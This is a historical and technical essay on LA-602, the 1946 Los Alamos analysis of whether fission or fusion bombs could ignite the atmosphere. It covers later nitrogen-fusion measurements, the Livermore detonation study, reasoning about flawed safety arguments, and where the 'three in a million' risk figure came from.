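Compressing the air would not change the outcome. A bomb's shock wave compresses the air, and nuclei in denser air collide more often, which speeds up fusion. But electrons also collide with nuclei more often, so the radiation increases in the same proportion. The safety factor is the ratio of the two rates, so it stays almost the same.

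At a factor of 1.6, the gain would have to be 60 percent higher to match the loss. The physicists had assumed that nuclei react every time they touch, which left little room for the cross section to be higher than their figure. An error in the loss estimate could have mattered more. They called the shrinking margin the only disquieting feature of their result, and it led them to question whether a bomb could heat air to 10 MeV at all.

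### How much air a bomb would have to heat

A small pocket of hot air cools because its fast particles escape, so the physicists needed to know how far those particles travel. When something at rest breaks in two, the lighter piece gets more of the energy. An alpha particle has a mass of 4 units and a magnesium nucleus 24, so the alpha particle gets 24/28 of the 17.7 MeV, or about 15 MeV.

In ordinary air, such a particle stops within about 20 centimeters, mostly because it knocks electrons out of atoms. In air at billions of degrees, the electrons are loose and already moving much faster than the alpha particle, and they slow it very little. The physicists used a range of about 57 meters.

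The smallest ball of air that could keep burning in this way is therefore about 57 meters in radius, and the energy needed to heat it follows in a few steps:

1. A ball of that radius has a volume of (4/3) × π × 57³, or about 780,000 cubic meters.
2. At 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter, it contains about 3 × 10³¹ of them.
3. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a nucleus has an average energy of 3/2 × 10 = 15 MeV.
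4. Heating all the nuclei therefore takes about 4.5 × 10³² MeV, or 7 × 10¹⁹ joules.

The electrons need energy as well. There are seven per nucleus, at about 1 MeV each, which brings the total to roughly 7 × 10³² MeV, or 10²⁰ joules.

Trinity's yield, equivalent to 25,000 tons of TNT, was about 10¹⁴ joules. Even if all of that had gone into heating the nuclei in the ball, it would have fallen short by a factor of about 700,000. The uranium and plutonium in a fission bomb have highly charged nuclei and radiate strongly, so most of the bomb's energy turns into radiation, which cannot push nitrogen nuclei up to millions of electron-volts. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed that at most 1 percent of the energy might be available to produce the temperature. This leaves about 10¹² joules, which is 70 million times too little even before counting the energy needed to heat the electrons.

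Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the ball would take about 1,400 tons of bomb material, even if all of it fissioned and no energy was wasted. If only 1 percent of the energy were available, it would take 140,000 tons, a solid block of more than 7,000 cubic meters. The plutonium core of the Trinity bomb weighed about 6 kilograms.

Denser air would make the ball smaller. If a shock wave squeezed the air to ten times its normal density, the alpha particles would stop in a tenth of the distance. The ball would have a thousandth of the volume and ten times as many nuclei in each cubic meter, so heating it would take a hundredth of the energy. Trinity's energy would still be too small by a factor of several hundred thousand.

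The physicists took Teller's hydrogen bomb more seriously. Deuterium nuclei carry a single charge and radiate weakly, so a bomb that burned deuterium would keep much more of its energy in moving particles, and the 1 percent allowance would no longer apply. Even so, heating the 57-meter ball would require completely burning about 300 tons of deuterium, or some 2,000 cubic meters of the liquid. Both this and the uranium estimate fit the LA-602 abstract, quoted by Inside Science, which refers to bombs with a volume "greater than 1,000 cubic meters".

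The more worrying possibility was a reaction that produced oxygen and carbon. These nuclei have charges of 8 and 6, compared with 2 for an alpha particle, so they collide more strongly with the surrounding nitrogen and stop much sooner. If all the energy came out this way, a ball of air about 7 meters in radius might be enough. That is roughly 1/500 as much air as before, and heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy of about 2,000 Trinity bombs, or 50 million tons of TNT. A few cubic meters of liquid deuterium could supply this if all of it burned and all the energy went into the ball.

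No one in 1946 could build such a bomb, but it was no longer absurd to imagine one. The physicists replied that the oxygen and carbon reaction releases about 10.5 MeV, compared with 17.7 MeV for the magnesium reaction. The lower energy cuts the gain by two-fifths and raises a safety factor of 1.6 to about 2.7. A smaller ball would therefore make a weaker fire. The most dangerous case would combine the short range of the heavy fragments with the energy of the magnesium reaction, but the two do not occur together.

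### Why a larger fire would lose even more

Their last argument dealt with a hot region that had somehow grown large. Until then, they had assumed that photons escape without hitting anything. This is reasonable for a small region, but over a longer path a photon is likely to hit an electron. This process is called Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering it.

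In very hot air, a photon that hits an electron usually gains energy, because bremsstrahlung produces photons that are on average less energetic than the electrons that emitted them (*The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory*, 2012). If the electron were at rest, the photon would lose energy instead. The photon carries the energy it gains out of the fire, and the electrons draw more from the nuclei to replace it.

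A low-energy photon travels about 50 meters through hot air between Compton collisions, and more energetic photons travel 100 meters or more. These distances are close to the 57 meters needed to hold alpha particles, so a ball of air large enough to do that is also large enough for photons to collide on the way out. Those collisions raise the energy loss above the bremsstrahlung rate on which the factor of 1.6 is based.

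The energy loss keeps growing as the fire spreads. LA-602 treats the burning region as an expanding shell, any small part of which becomes nearly flat as the shell grows. It calculates that such a front could travel on the order of 100 meters before photons had scattered often enough to put it out. The atmosphere is many kilometers deep, so the fire would go out long before it had used up the air above the test site. This also covers the oxygen and carbon case, because a fire that started in a ball with a 7-meter radius would still have to grow through the sizes at which Compton scattering takes over.

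The same effect, Compton scattering, was an obstacle for Soviet physicists when they tried to build a hydrogen bomb from a long tube of deuterium, because it drained energy from the fuel they wanted to burn. According to the Moscow history, they calculated that energy gains and losses balanced exactly, but their estimate of the Compton effect was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so they couldn't tell whether the bomb would work.

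For air, the three physicists could tolerate an error of that size in the Compton effect, because the effect only added to an energy loss that was already larger than the gain. They concluded in the abstract that the effect would make a chain reaction in air impossible, but at the end of the report they still asked for more work.

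## How much doubt did the calculation leave, and what removed it?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended LA-602 less confidently than they began it. In the abstract they wrote that a chain reaction in air was not "likely", then that it was "impossible". On the last page they wrote only that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. They acknowledged that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going, and they called further work "highly desirable". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons who quotes these lines on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, suspects that most people who know the story have never read that far.

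The remark about other modes of burning concerns the argument that a growing fire puts itself out. The three physicists had treated the burning front as a flat wave, and a front with some other structure might lose less energy to Compton scattering. But their basic comparison of gain and loss doesn't depend on the fire's shape, because at any given temperature a cubic centimeter of hot air radiates more energy than its nitrogen can supply. Another mode of burning could have ignited the atmosphere only if one of the basic rates was also wrong.

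The lack of experiments was a more serious gap. Earlier in the report, at the point where the safety factor is smallest, the physicists had already said they wanted better measurements of how readily nitrogen reacts, even though they thought a bomb could hardly heat air to anything near 10 MeV.

To cancel the safety factor of 1.6, the cross section would have to be 60 percent larger than the guessed 2 barns. That would require the nuclei to react whenever their centers came within about 10 femtometers of each other, instead of 8. Modern measurements of nuclear size put the distance at which they touch nearer 6 or 7, and the nuclear force fades within a few femtometers of a nucleus's surface. So the guess left a larger margin than the factor of 1.6 suggests, though nobody had tested it in 1946.

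On the last page, the physicists also warned that even if the reaction stopped after a few hundred meters, the shock through the ground and the radioactive contamination might still be catastrophic worldwide. They gave no figures, but if one nitrogen nucleus in a hundred fused within 200 meters of the explosion, the release would be about 4,500 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), roughly 90 times that of the largest bomb ever tested.

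### Two letters

Teller had sounded surer of the Super's safety in his October 1945 letter to Fermi, and had called Trinity the riskier test. He reasoned that the energy in a Super would be no more concentrated than in an atomic bomb. This is a fair point about temperature, but it ignores that a larger bomb can heat a larger ball of air. LA-602, which Teller signed the following year, concedes that a bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous than a fission bomb.

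Teller was plainly too confident about the Super, so the contrast between the letter and the report gives some support to Wellerstein's suspicion that he exaggerated the doubt about Trinity for effect, though it doesn't show that he invented it.

The other letter came from Percy Bridgman, an expert on matter at high pressure who won the Nobel Prize later in 1946. That summer the United States was going to test atomic bombs on ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a series called Operation Crossroads, and planned to set off at least one of them under water. Bridgman wrote to Bethe that an underwater explosion might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the kind of reasoning involved. When people push far into new territory, he wrote, "Even the best human intellect has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen". An argument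 for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to him.

According to Wellerstein, Bridgman did not really expect the world to end, and was more afraid that the public would later learn how flimsy the case for safety had been and turn against science altogether. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, forwarded the warning to General Groves on March 13, 1946. Wellerstein found no clear sign that it changed anything, but he wonders whether it prompted the three physicists to write LA-602.

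The timing fits whether they finished the report in April or in August. The contents fit less well, because Bridgman had asked about water and LA-602 deals with air, treating the sea only as a source of steam. The physicists did have a good answer for him. Ordinary hydrogen fuses far too slowly, only about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 in seawater is deuterium, and the work on the Super had shown that even pure liquid deuterium was hard to ignite. Bethe's public article on whether air or water could explode appeared two days after Bradbury's message, too soon to have been a response to it. Its title shows that people were already asking about both.

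### Measuring the nitrogen reaction

The measurement called for in LA-602 began in 1951. Alex Zucker, a physicist at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was assigned to find out whether hydrogen bombs could ignite the atmosphere, according to a history from Y-12, the plant there that had separated uranium for the wartime bomb. Someone at Oak Ridge, or above it, cared enough about the question to pay for a new machine. Wellerstein writes that there isn't much evidence of the problem troubling scientists after 1946, which may be true for most of them.

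The machine was a cyclotron, which uses a magnet to bend charged particles into a widening spiral while an electric field speeds them up. Zucker and a colleague had built a source of nitrogen atoms with three electrons missing. The energy a particle can reach in a given cyclotron grows with the square of its charge, so a triply charged nitrogen ion can reach nine times the energy of a singly charged one. They installed the cyclotron in one of the huge magnets left over from separating uranium, which took about nine months.

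Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953), in *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, used Oak Ridge's 63-inch cyclotron to bombard targets at energies of up to 30 MeV and identified the reaction products by their radioactivity. When a moving nucleus hits one of the same mass at rest, half of its energy is available for a reaction, so a 30 MeV nitrogen ion striking a nitrogen nucleus provides 15 MeV, well above the barrier of nearly 9 MeV. Experimenters could now reach energies at which the 1946 report had relied on a guess. The paper came out the year after the first test of the hydrogen bomb's principle, so the open literature contained no such measurement at the time of the test.

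Better data on nitrogen pairs came much later. Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland (1976), in *Measurement of fusion cross sections*, measured how often two nitrogen-14 nuclei fuse at low energies. They also studied a reaction in which a neutron moves from one nucleus to the other without fusion. That reaction releases only about 0.3 MeV, whereas LA-602 assumed 17.7 MeV for every reaction.

In 1982 Paul DeYoung published measurements of the fusion cross section from 7 to 25 MeV, in steps of about a quarter of an MeV, using the gamma rays from eleven product nuclei. This range matters most for ignition because nuclei in air at a temperature of 10 MeV typically collide with energies of 15 to 20 MeV. He found that the cross section stops growing at a lower value than earlier results had led physicists to expect.

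That value is about 1 barn, half of what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed. Halving the cross section doubles the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to about 3.2, even if every reaction still releases the full 17.7 MeV.

LA-602 relied partly on the claim that no bomb under consideration could heat enough air. In its most worrying case, with oxygen and carbon as products, the necessary energy was about 50 megatons. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about that size in 1961. The test did not threaten to ignite the atmosphere, because no bomb puts all its energy into nitrogen nuclei in a ball of air 7 meters in radius. But the claim about bomb size could not hold indefinitely, and as bombs got bigger, the argument had to rely more on the comparison of energy gain and loss.

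### Dudley, Bethe and the Livermore calculation

In November 1975, two years after LA-602 became public, the Chicago radiation physicist H. C. Dudley warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might still set off the "ultimate catastrophe", a phrase he took from Compton's 1959 interview. He wanted someone to repeat the calculation on a modern computer.

Other physicists were scornful. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked on arms control, titled his letter "Taxes Credulity". Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere and that Buck had misunderstood Compton, as Horgan recounts. Bethe agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good reasons for avoiding one.

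Bethe was right about the air, but Dudley's request was still reasonable because the best available calculation was almost thirty years old and the report presenting it had called for more work. Wellerstein thinks the article probably prompted *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, a 1979 study by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory.

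Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had traced the course of a nitrogen fire and shown that it would die out. Weaver and Wood instead derived conditions that any nuclear detonation must meet to travel an arbitrarily long distance through a layer of fluid, such as an atmosphere or an ocean, and then checked whether the Earth meets them. If a planet fails even one of these conditions, such a detonation is impossible there, whatever the details of the reaction.

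They considered two kinds of detonation. In one, the radiation becomes about as hot as the matter it passes through. In the other, the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in LA-602's calculation for nitrogen. They also calculated the contribution of fusion chain reactions, in which the products of one reaction set off others. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain a spreading detonation "under any circumstances".

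This largely answers the 1946 remark about a "less simple mode of burning". Weaver and Wood assumed a flat layer, which leaves open the question of other shapes. But a fire that had spread for hundreds of kilometers through the atmosphere would have to be a flat layer, because the atmosphere itself is a flat layer.

Weaver and Wood also calculated how different the Earth would have to be for an ocean to burn. It would need twenty times as much deuterium, about one hydrogen atom in 300, and something would have to release 2 × 10⁷ megatons to start the burning. They called this energy "fantastic". It is about 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 Soviet bomb. Wellerstein notes that the asteroid that struck Mexico at the end of the age of the dinosaurs released more, perhaps 120 million megatons. But an impact spreads its energy through an enormous mass of rock and water and never gets hot enough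 for much fusion, so it isn't a natural test of whether an ocean could burn.

The ocean's deuterium concentration is about one in 6,000, and ignition would need about one in 300. Giving both figures is more informative than just saying that ignition is impossible, because they show how large a mistake about the ocean would have to be before it mattered. LA-602 gives the same kind of information for air, but there the gap was a factor of 1.6 and part of it rested on a guess.

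Weaver and Wood were not complete outsiders, since Wood was a protégé of Teller's and Teller had helped to found the Livermore laboratory. But they used a new method and published in an ordinary physics journal, where anyone could look for mistakes.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Bridgman's complaint, that people can't imagine everything that might go wrong, has a more exact form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific risk estimate gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. They were writing about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. If X means that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it has a flaw, then

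P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number that the experts report. P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and P(¬A) is the probability that it is flawed. Flaws here include failures of the background theory and mistakes in the calculation, so they cover more than what risk analysts usually call model uncertainty.

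Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand that the disaster would happen if it did. The two terms are then

- sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake, so lowering their estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

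A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh estimate for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of doses wrong, even though staff try hard to get them right. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake, far more than the risk it reported, which was under two in a billion per year.

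When an argument puts a probability almost at zero, doubt about the argument can only raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room to lower it. With middling probabilities, a flaw might just as well have made the danger look too large. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it is equally likely to do so. This reply doesn't apply to igniting the atmosphere, because physicists did have a mechanism in mind for that.

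"Probing the Improbable" also separates three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. In Richard Hamming's story, he could vouch for the arithmetic, but he paced the corridor because the model contained formulas for nuclear reactions that no one could have checked by experiment. The model was also the weak point in LA-602. Its theory of how electrons radiate was sound, and modern recalculation gives nearly the same energy loss.

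If LA-602 is sound, the chance of ignition is zero, so all the remaining risk lies in the second term of the formula. Suppose a skeptical reader in 1946 had allowed one chance in 100 that the report had a serious flaw, which seems fair for a secret document that few people had reviewed. If the air would have burned in one in a thousand of those cases, the risk is one in 100,000. If it would have burned in one in a million, the risk is one in 100 million. No experiment measures the chance of ignition given a flaw. It depends on how the argument is built and on what else would have to go wrong at the same time.

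LA-602 does better here than a single chain of reasoning would, because it argues separately that hot air loses energy faster than it gains it, that a bomb can't heat enough air, and that Compton scattering would quench a large fire. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider for a similar arrangement, in which each argument covers the case where the previous one fails. Separate arguments help only if they don't share a weakness.

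The first two arguments in LA-602 are fairly unlikely to fail together. The second, that a bomb can't heat enough air, depends on alpha particles travelling 57 meters before they stop. If they stopped within 20 centimeters, as they do in cold air, about 5 percent of Trinity's energy would be enough to heat the required ball of air, and the argument would nearly collapse. The alpha particles travel so far because they lose energy very slowly to hot electrons. If they lost it quickly, the electrons would get hotter and radiate more, which would strengthen the first argument.

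### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues write that for such risks "it is not enough to make conservative estimates", because choosing the worst value for each number doesn't protect against a missing process. This bears directly on LA-602, and their main example of a missing process comes from the same weapons laboratory.

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. The designers counted on neutrons splitting lithium-6 into helium and tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7, and each reaction produced extra tritium and released another neutron.

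Ord and colleagues describe this as a neglected decay of lithium-7, but lithium-7 is stable, and the designers neglected what fast neutrons do to it. Either way, the theory was fine and the model left something out. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. According to a 2001 mailing-list post by John Clark, which retells a story from Bernard O'Keefe's book *Nuclear Hostages*, some experienced observers 50 miles away thought for a few seconds that the atmosphere had caught fire. The story is second-hand, but it resembles Conant's reaction at Trinity.

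Toby Ord, the philosopher who was first author of the 2008 paper, later compared the two calculations in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that American weapons scientists made two major predictions about fusion and got one right and one wrong. He concludes that this record wasn't good enough to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't claim that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50 percent.

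The comparison is apt partly because the same small community made both predictions in secret, and both depended on nuclear reactions that its members had not measured under the relevant conditions. Trinity's yield also supports Ord, since both bombs released roughly two to five times the energy that the theorists had forecast. An error of that size would not matter against a 70-million-fold energy shortfall, but it is larger than LA-602's smallest margin of 1.6.

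The comparison fails because the Bravo designers were predicting the yield they thought most likely, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for the most dangerous result they could not exclude. If the Bravo team had worked the same way, it would have treated all the lithium as fuel, since nobody had shown that lithium-7 was inert, and its upper limit would have been much higher than 8 megatons.

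We can also check whether the nitrogen calculation could have missed a surprise like lithium-7. Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can release at most 27.2 MeV, by merging into silicon-28. If every collision did that, and all the energy somehow stayed in the air instead of leaving as a gamma ray, the minimum safety factor would fall from 1.6 to about 1.04. That is uncomfortably close to 1 but still above it, and using the measured cross section would double the factor.

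The other possible source of doubt is oxygen, which LA-602 left out much as the Bravo designers left out lithium-7. If oxygen nuclei also reacted with each other and with nitrogen every time they touched, the energy gain would rise by roughly 45 percent, because oxygen makes up a fifth of the air. But the energy loss would rise by about 70 percent, because an oxygen nucleus has a charge of 8 and brings eight electrons with it. On this rough estimate, leaving oxygen out made the air look slightly more dangerous than it was.

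Ord's comparison fits the wartime decision better than it fits LA-602. Bethe's quick estimate in 1942 depended on one unmeasured quantity, just as the Bravo prediction depended on how lithium-7 would behave. If the physicists' confidence in July 1945 still came mainly from that estimate, they were relying on the kind of argument that failed at Bravo nine years later. If Hawkins's factor of 60 dates from 1943, they already had a worst-case calculation, though a cruder one than LA-602's.

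## Where does the figure of three in a million come from, and who accepted the risk?

The figure of three in a million comes from a magazine article by a novelist, published fourteen years after Trinity. Many accounts say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at about this figure and went ahead anyway, but none of the surviving calculations gives a probability that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming remembered a physicist talking about such a probability but gave no number.

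### Pearl Buck's article

A 1959 article by Pearl S. Buck, who won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Literature, recounts her conversation with Compton about Oppenheimer's visit to Michigan. It appeared in the *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. The number comes near the end, in a paragraph that Inside Science reprints, where Buck summarizes Compton instead of quoting him. She writes that he would not have proceeded if calculation had shown the chance of vaporizing the Earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". She adds that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", and so the project continued.

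Buck claims that Compton set a limit, and that someone calculated the actual chance and found it just under that limit. Compton could have set a limit without any physics, but the second claim is almost certainly wrong. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and no result from which anyone could derive one. He finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. It would also be an odd coincidence for a real calculation to give a figure just below a limit Compton had already chosen.

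### Compton's own version

Compton had already told the story in his 1956 memoir, where he set a stricter standard. He wrote that unless Oppenheimer's group reached a firm conclusion that atomic bombs could not explode the air or the sea, "these bombs must never be made" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age*, 2017). He gave no probability in that passage. Kent and Philip Ball both cite Buck for the number, as Dudley did in 1975.

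So many of Buck's quotations match Compton's memoir that Ball wonders in Nautilus how much of the interview really took place. But Buck apparently didn't get the figure of three in a million from the book, so either Compton told her something like it or she made it up. If she had made it up, she would more likely have chosen one in a million.

Kent concludes that Compton probably did say it. If Buck had misunderstood him, Compton could easily have said so, and he had good reason to, since the statement made him look willing to risk humanity's future. Compton lived until 1962, and AI Impacts notes that he was still giving lectures in the month before he died, but no one has found a correction.

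Compton's silence is only modest evidence, though. As Kent himself observes, the article caused no controversy in 1959, so Compton may have felt no need to reply. Physicists began arguing about the number only when Dudley repeated it, thirteen years after Compton's death.

Bethe explained the figure in two different ways. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In April 2000 Kent asked him about it through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". The second explanation implies that Compton did give the figure. The most likely explanation is that Buck asked Compton how sure he had needed to be, Compton gave a very small number to convey what he meant by a firm conclusion, and Buck assumed the number came from a calculation.

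### How the number changed

Dudley's 1975 article presented three in a million as the physicists' estimate of the chance of ignition. By 2001 people were repeating the figure without knowing its source. In *Igniting the atmosphere ref*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, asked a mailing list for a reputable account of the episode. He listed the claims he had found, including odds of three in one million, beside which he wrote "how? who?" Clark replied that he had heard the figure too but couldn't remember where.

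Later writers changed the number itself. According to an addendum to the Bethe interview that Horgan published in 2015, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than "one in three million". That is about a ninth of Buck's figure, and whoever wrote it probably swapped the words. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimate by Compton and his colleagues as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure and about 90 times the addendum's.

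Both versions also present a limit as an estimate and connect it to the decision to hold the Trinity test. Compton, at the Chicago laboratory, had little say in that decision. If he did set a limit, 1942 is a more plausible date, because he was then Oppenheimer's superior and could have stopped the Berkeley work.

Engels and colleagues, who call the story "apocryphal", named the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". Their constant is an estimate of risk, whereas Compton, as far as anyone can show, only set a limit on acceptable risk.

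### Impossible or improbable

In 1976, Bethe objected mainly to giving odds at all. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities", he wrote. "It is simply impossible."

The Trinity bomb could not physically have ignited the atmosphere. If one had been exploded on each of a million identical Earths, all of them would have survived. The Livermore laboratory confirmed this again in December 1975, when its director, Roger Batzel, answered an inquiry from Washington about Dudley's article. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) described a computer calculation that started with a 375-megaton explosion, equal to about 15,000 Trinity bombs. Above the electrical barrier, the calculation used a cross section five times the geometric size of the nuclei. It also kept the cross section at 1 barn for collisions as weak as 0.005 MeV, where real nitrogen nuclei practically never react.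 The reactions still stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the bomb.

But people also use probabilities to say how sure they are of something that nature has already settled. The thousandth digit of π either is a 7 or it isn't, but someone who hasn't looked it up can sensibly put the chance that it is at one in ten. This is subjective probability, and it is the only sense in which Compton's number could mean anything. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations, so Compton had reason to be less sure than Bethe was. Bethe seems to have meant probability in this sense too when he told Kent, through Gottfried, that three in a million was "far, far too large", because calling a number too large implies that some smaller number would be about right.

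A limit of three in a million is very demanding when it applies to confidence. A person who met it would be wrong in only about one of every 330,000 equally confident judgments. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, if there is one chance in a thousand that the safety argument contains a serious flaw, then to stay within Compton's limit a person must also believe that the air would burn in no more than three of every thousand cases where the argument is flawed.

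A skeptical reader of LA-602 could have put the risk at one in 100,000 or at one in 100 million, depending on how likely the air was to burn if the report was flawed. The first figure is about three times Compton's limit, so under that limit the project should have stopped. The second is 1/300 of it. The decision would have depended on a likelihood that no one could measure. The rule in Compton's memoir was easier to apply, because Oppenheimer's group could at least say whether it had reached a firm conclusion.

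### What the limit would have meant

AI Impacts works out the expected number of deaths at Compton's limit by multiplying the probability by the world population in 1945:

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 7,000 deaths

For each person alive at the time, the risk would have been about the same as that of a single skydiving jump. The Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day on average, so 7,000 expected deaths is about as many as the war killed every six hours. Anyone who counted only expected deaths among the living, and who believed that Hitler might get the bomb first, could have defended the limit quite easily in 1942.

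This defense was much weaker by the day of the test. Compton had compared the danger with Nazi rule, not with a longer war against Japan, and Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered the limit between the surrender and the test, and most of the physicists thought the question was already settled.

The sum also leaves out everyone who would never have been born. AI Impacts uses estimates of 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴ future people, which give expected losses of 30 million to 3 × 10⁴⁸ lives, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how many future people there might be and how much they count.

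Kent had made the same kind of calculation about a different danger. In 1999 Brookhaven was preparing to open its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists argued on theoretical grounds that this would not happen, and used astronomical evidence to put an upper limit on its probability. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars don't explode as often as they would if strangelets were easy to make.

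Physicists writing for CERN, the European laboratory, used evidence from stars to put the risk below two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this a "safe and stringent" bound. Kent multiplied it by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have authorized a collider certain to kill 120 people, so a bound that allowed an equally bad risk couldn't by itself show that the collider was safe. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called this multiplication "absurd".

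In the first version of its report, Brookhaven's own group wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 on the risk still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed such reassurances and said it was not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Its most cautious revised bound, one in 100,000, still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the old report.

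These were upper bounds, and Kent acknowledges that the true risk may well have been zero. Buck, by contrast, presents three in a million as just above the actual risk. Compton's limit was still 150 times the bound that Kent thought inadequate.

Kent suggested a standard based on British rules for nuclear waste, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The same number of expected deaths, spread over 6 billion people, gives

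5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Counting future generations, he reached 10⁻²². He cites an estimate that the probability of a 10-kilometer asteroid hitting the Earth is about 10⁻⁸ per year. Compton's limit of three in a million equals about 300 years of that risk.

A theoretical argument alone probably could not meet Kent's standard. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when a mistake could mean global catastrophe. Kent argues that more research, done well before the experiment, could have lowered the collider bounds considerably. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

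### Who decided

Most of the people who went ahead with Trinity didn't think they were accepting a risk. Compton is the only one on record as naming an acceptable level, and the source for that is Buck's article. Oppenheimer consulted Compton in July 1942, about two months before Groves took charge of the project, so scientists made the first decision to carry on.

The same group continued to handle the question. The project's secrecy rules kept most people from learning about anything outside their own work. In his introduction to Serber's lectures, the historian Richard Rhodes explains that Oppenheimer persuaded the army to allow open discussion inside Los Alamos. This is why Hamming could ask what he was checking and then complain about the physics. But the men who did the calculations were also building the bomb, and Teller wanted to build a much bigger one. The paper on strangelet bounds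 recommends assigning a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the case for safety. Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have had that job, although Teller came closest when he kept the question open after Bethe dismissed it.

Batzel's letter cites a 1952 paper on atmospheric ignition that Gregory Breit, a Yale physicist who had led the bomb-design work before Oppenheimer, wrote for a conference at Oak Ridge. Even this outside examination came seven years after the test, and the government kept it secret until February 2, 1973, the day it also declassified LA-602. So the public had Buck's number for almost fourteen years before anyone without a security clearance could read the calculation.

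In Christopher Nolan's 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances are "near zero", and Groves replies, "Zero would be nice." Los Alamos National Laboratory says that a version of this conversation really happened, but the one it describes was between Teller and Bethe, without Groves. Bethe went away and came back an hour later to say "rubbish".

Groves knew about the fear of atmospheric ignition by the eve of the test. He wrote in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that Fermi's betting on it had annoyed him. His adviser Conant thought the physicists had already settled the matter. But there is no known record of anyone presenting the risk to Groves and asking him to accept it.

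There is even less evidence for the people above him. According to a reader's comment on Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that he found no historical evidence that the scientists ever raised the issue with civilian authorities. This seems to conflict with the complaint, probably Serber's, that the risk had got into a document that went to Washington, but that document may have gone only to the project's own offices there.

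One later document did get closer to senior officials. In October 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Teller wrote a letter to Fermi that called the first test the riskier one. Wellerstein found the letter in the files of the Interim Committee, which had advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy.

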